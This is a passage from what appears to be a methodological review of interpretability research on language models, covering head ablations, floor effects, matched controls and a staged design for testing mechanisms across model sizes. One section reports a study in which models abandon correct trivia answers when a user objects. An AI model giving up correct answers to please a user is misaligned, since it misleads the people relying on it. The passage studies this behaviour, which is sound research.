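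The count for Pythia-160M on repeated tokens is probably a floor effect. The model's loss was 7.7 nats worse than random guessing, so ablation had no successful behaviour to damage. Venkatesh concludes that the model has no functional induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. But Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in the same model's indirect object circuit, so the flat ablation curve is weak evidence that these heads are absent.

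The Qwen results need a different control. In the two larger models, the most important head for indirect objects is in the first layer, and removing that layer's attention also destroys nearly all recall of facts. Venkatesh compared removing the top head with removing a random one from a middle layer, which did no damage. But the model may need its first layer for almost everything, so other heads from that layer would be a fairer comparison.

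*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* shows how much this choice can matter.

In that 2026 paper, removing a single early head from a 7-billion-parameter model cut accuracy on school maths problems from 68.8% to 1.4%. Of three random early heads removed for comparison, two changed the score by less than two points, but the third lowered it by 45 points. The paper draws no causal conclusion from this. It calls for a comparison with 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers, and for a check on whether the damaged model can still produce an answer in the right format.

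Models of the same size can differ too, even with the same training data. Kapl and colleagues trained three versions of a 3B model on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One had all its layers from the start, one began with four layers and grew by duplicating them, and one ran a block of layers twice. When the researchers ablated large numbers of induction heads, the last two lost more of their ability to learn from examples than the first. Each version was trained only once, so some of this difference could be chance.

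### An effect in one model out of three

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) started from a null result in small models and asked whether it would hold in larger ones. In their setup, a model answers a trivia question correctly, the user objects, and the model either keeps its answer or switches to a wrong one. They looked for a direction in the model's activations that separates these two outcomes.

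Before collecting data, they set a minimum of 0.70 for how well a direction must separate the two cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three models with 7 billion or more parameters reached it, and none of the five with 3 billion or fewer did. They then removed the direction from three of the models and measured how often each still abandoned a right answer.

| Model | Separation | Wrong switches before | Change in points | 95% interval |
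|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.63 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.78 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

A floor effect can't explain the two null results, because all three models switched often enough that the rate could have fallen. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction has a causal role only where it separates the cases well.

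The evidence for a difference between sizes is weaker than the table suggests. The interval for Qwen 1.5B includes a fall of 4.8 points, so the effect may be the same in the small model as in the large one. The change in the larger model minus the change in the smaller is −2.7 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −8 to +3. The best-supported difference is between Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, which come from different families but are nearly the same size. That difference is 6.2 points, and its interval excludes zero.

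The Llama 8B result has a separate problem because the model was not behaving normally. It fell into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations when run with the ablation software, whether or not the direction was removed, compared with under 1% when run with the ordinary software. The comparison between runs with and without the ablation is still fair.

### What the larger model's result implies

If the prediction succeeds, researchers have good evidence about the larger model. They also learn that the proposed mechanism can do the task in at least one network similar to the small model, but they still don't know whether the small model has that mechanism or why it fails.

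A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The hypothesis may be wrong, or the larger model may use another method, as with the negative mover heads. Backup components can also hide the effect of an ablation. A failed prediction therefore does not by itself refute a claim about the small model.

A calculation shows how much depends on the similarity between models. Suppose a researcher thinks the copying heads in a small model are equally likely to be general or specific to names. The chance that the larger model's copying heads are general is 80% if the small model's heads are general and 40% if they are specific to names. Assume that the experiment on the larger model is always accurate.

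P(general in the small model | success) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.67

P(general in the small model | failure) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25

If the prediction succeeds on the larger model, the researcher's confidence in the hypothesis about the smaller model rises from 50% to 67%. If it fails, confidence falls to 25%. If the two models' mechanisms were unrelated, the prediction would be equally likely to succeed whether or not the hypothesis was true, so neither result would change the researcher's confidence. Testing more prompts makes the larger model's result more precise without making the two models more alike.

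### A stronger design

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by measuring the similarity on a task both models can do. A study that combined the best features of the experiments above would work as follows.

1. **Choose models from one family.** Their data and architecture should be as similar as possible. Pythia is a good choice because all sizes trained on the same data. The small Llama 3.2 models are a poor choice for comparing sizes, because Meta made them by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B and training them to imitate larger models.
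2. **Find a bridging task.** Both models must do it well, and it should be close to the task the small model fails. For Colored Objects, a version with two objects might work. The researchers find the mechanism in both models and check that its parts have the same function.
3. **Fix the prediction in advance.** It should state which kind of head matters, the direction and smallest meaningful size of the effect, and what result would count against the hypothesis.
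4. **Measure headroom.** The larger model needs a clear preference for right answers over plausible wrong ones, on the same prompts as the ablation.
5. **Use matched controls.** The researchers compare the chosen heads with many random sets from the same layers, as Huang did, and test them on prompts they did not use to choose the heads.
6. **Return to the small model.** They check whether the corresponding heads attend to the right places on the failed task, and whether correcting them improves the answer.

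The bridging task should be as close as possible in difficulty to the real one, because a model may handle easy and hard examples differently. Venkatesh needed 93 ablations to remove 80% of Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on 84 facts that all three Pythia models knew, but only four to do the same on the 357 facts that Pythia-6.9B itself knew. An experiment limited to the shared facts would have misrepresented how the larger model recalls the rest.

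Committing to predictions in advance has already proved useful. Aamir and Bin Adil predicted that, in models of every size, user objections would turn right answers wrong more often than they turned wrong answers right. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, the first rate was five times the second. At 14B the ratio was only 0.7, so the prediction failed, and they reported that it had.

A more capable model can show an unwanted behaviour less often, which leaves less room to measure a reduction. Qwen2.5 14B gave up right answers less often than any other model in that study, which left fewer examples for estimating the direction. An intermediate-sized model may then be the best one to test, and testing several sizes would also show whether the effect changes gradually or appears in only one model.

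The last step connects the result to the original question. In the colour task, researchers could force GPT-2 small's inhibition heads to attend to the wrong colours, as Merullo and colleagues did in GPT-2 medium. If the mover heads responded in the same way and accuracy rose, the small model would have a working selection mechanism that lacks the right input. If the mover heads did not respond, the problem would more likely lie in those heads or in their connection to the inhibition heads.
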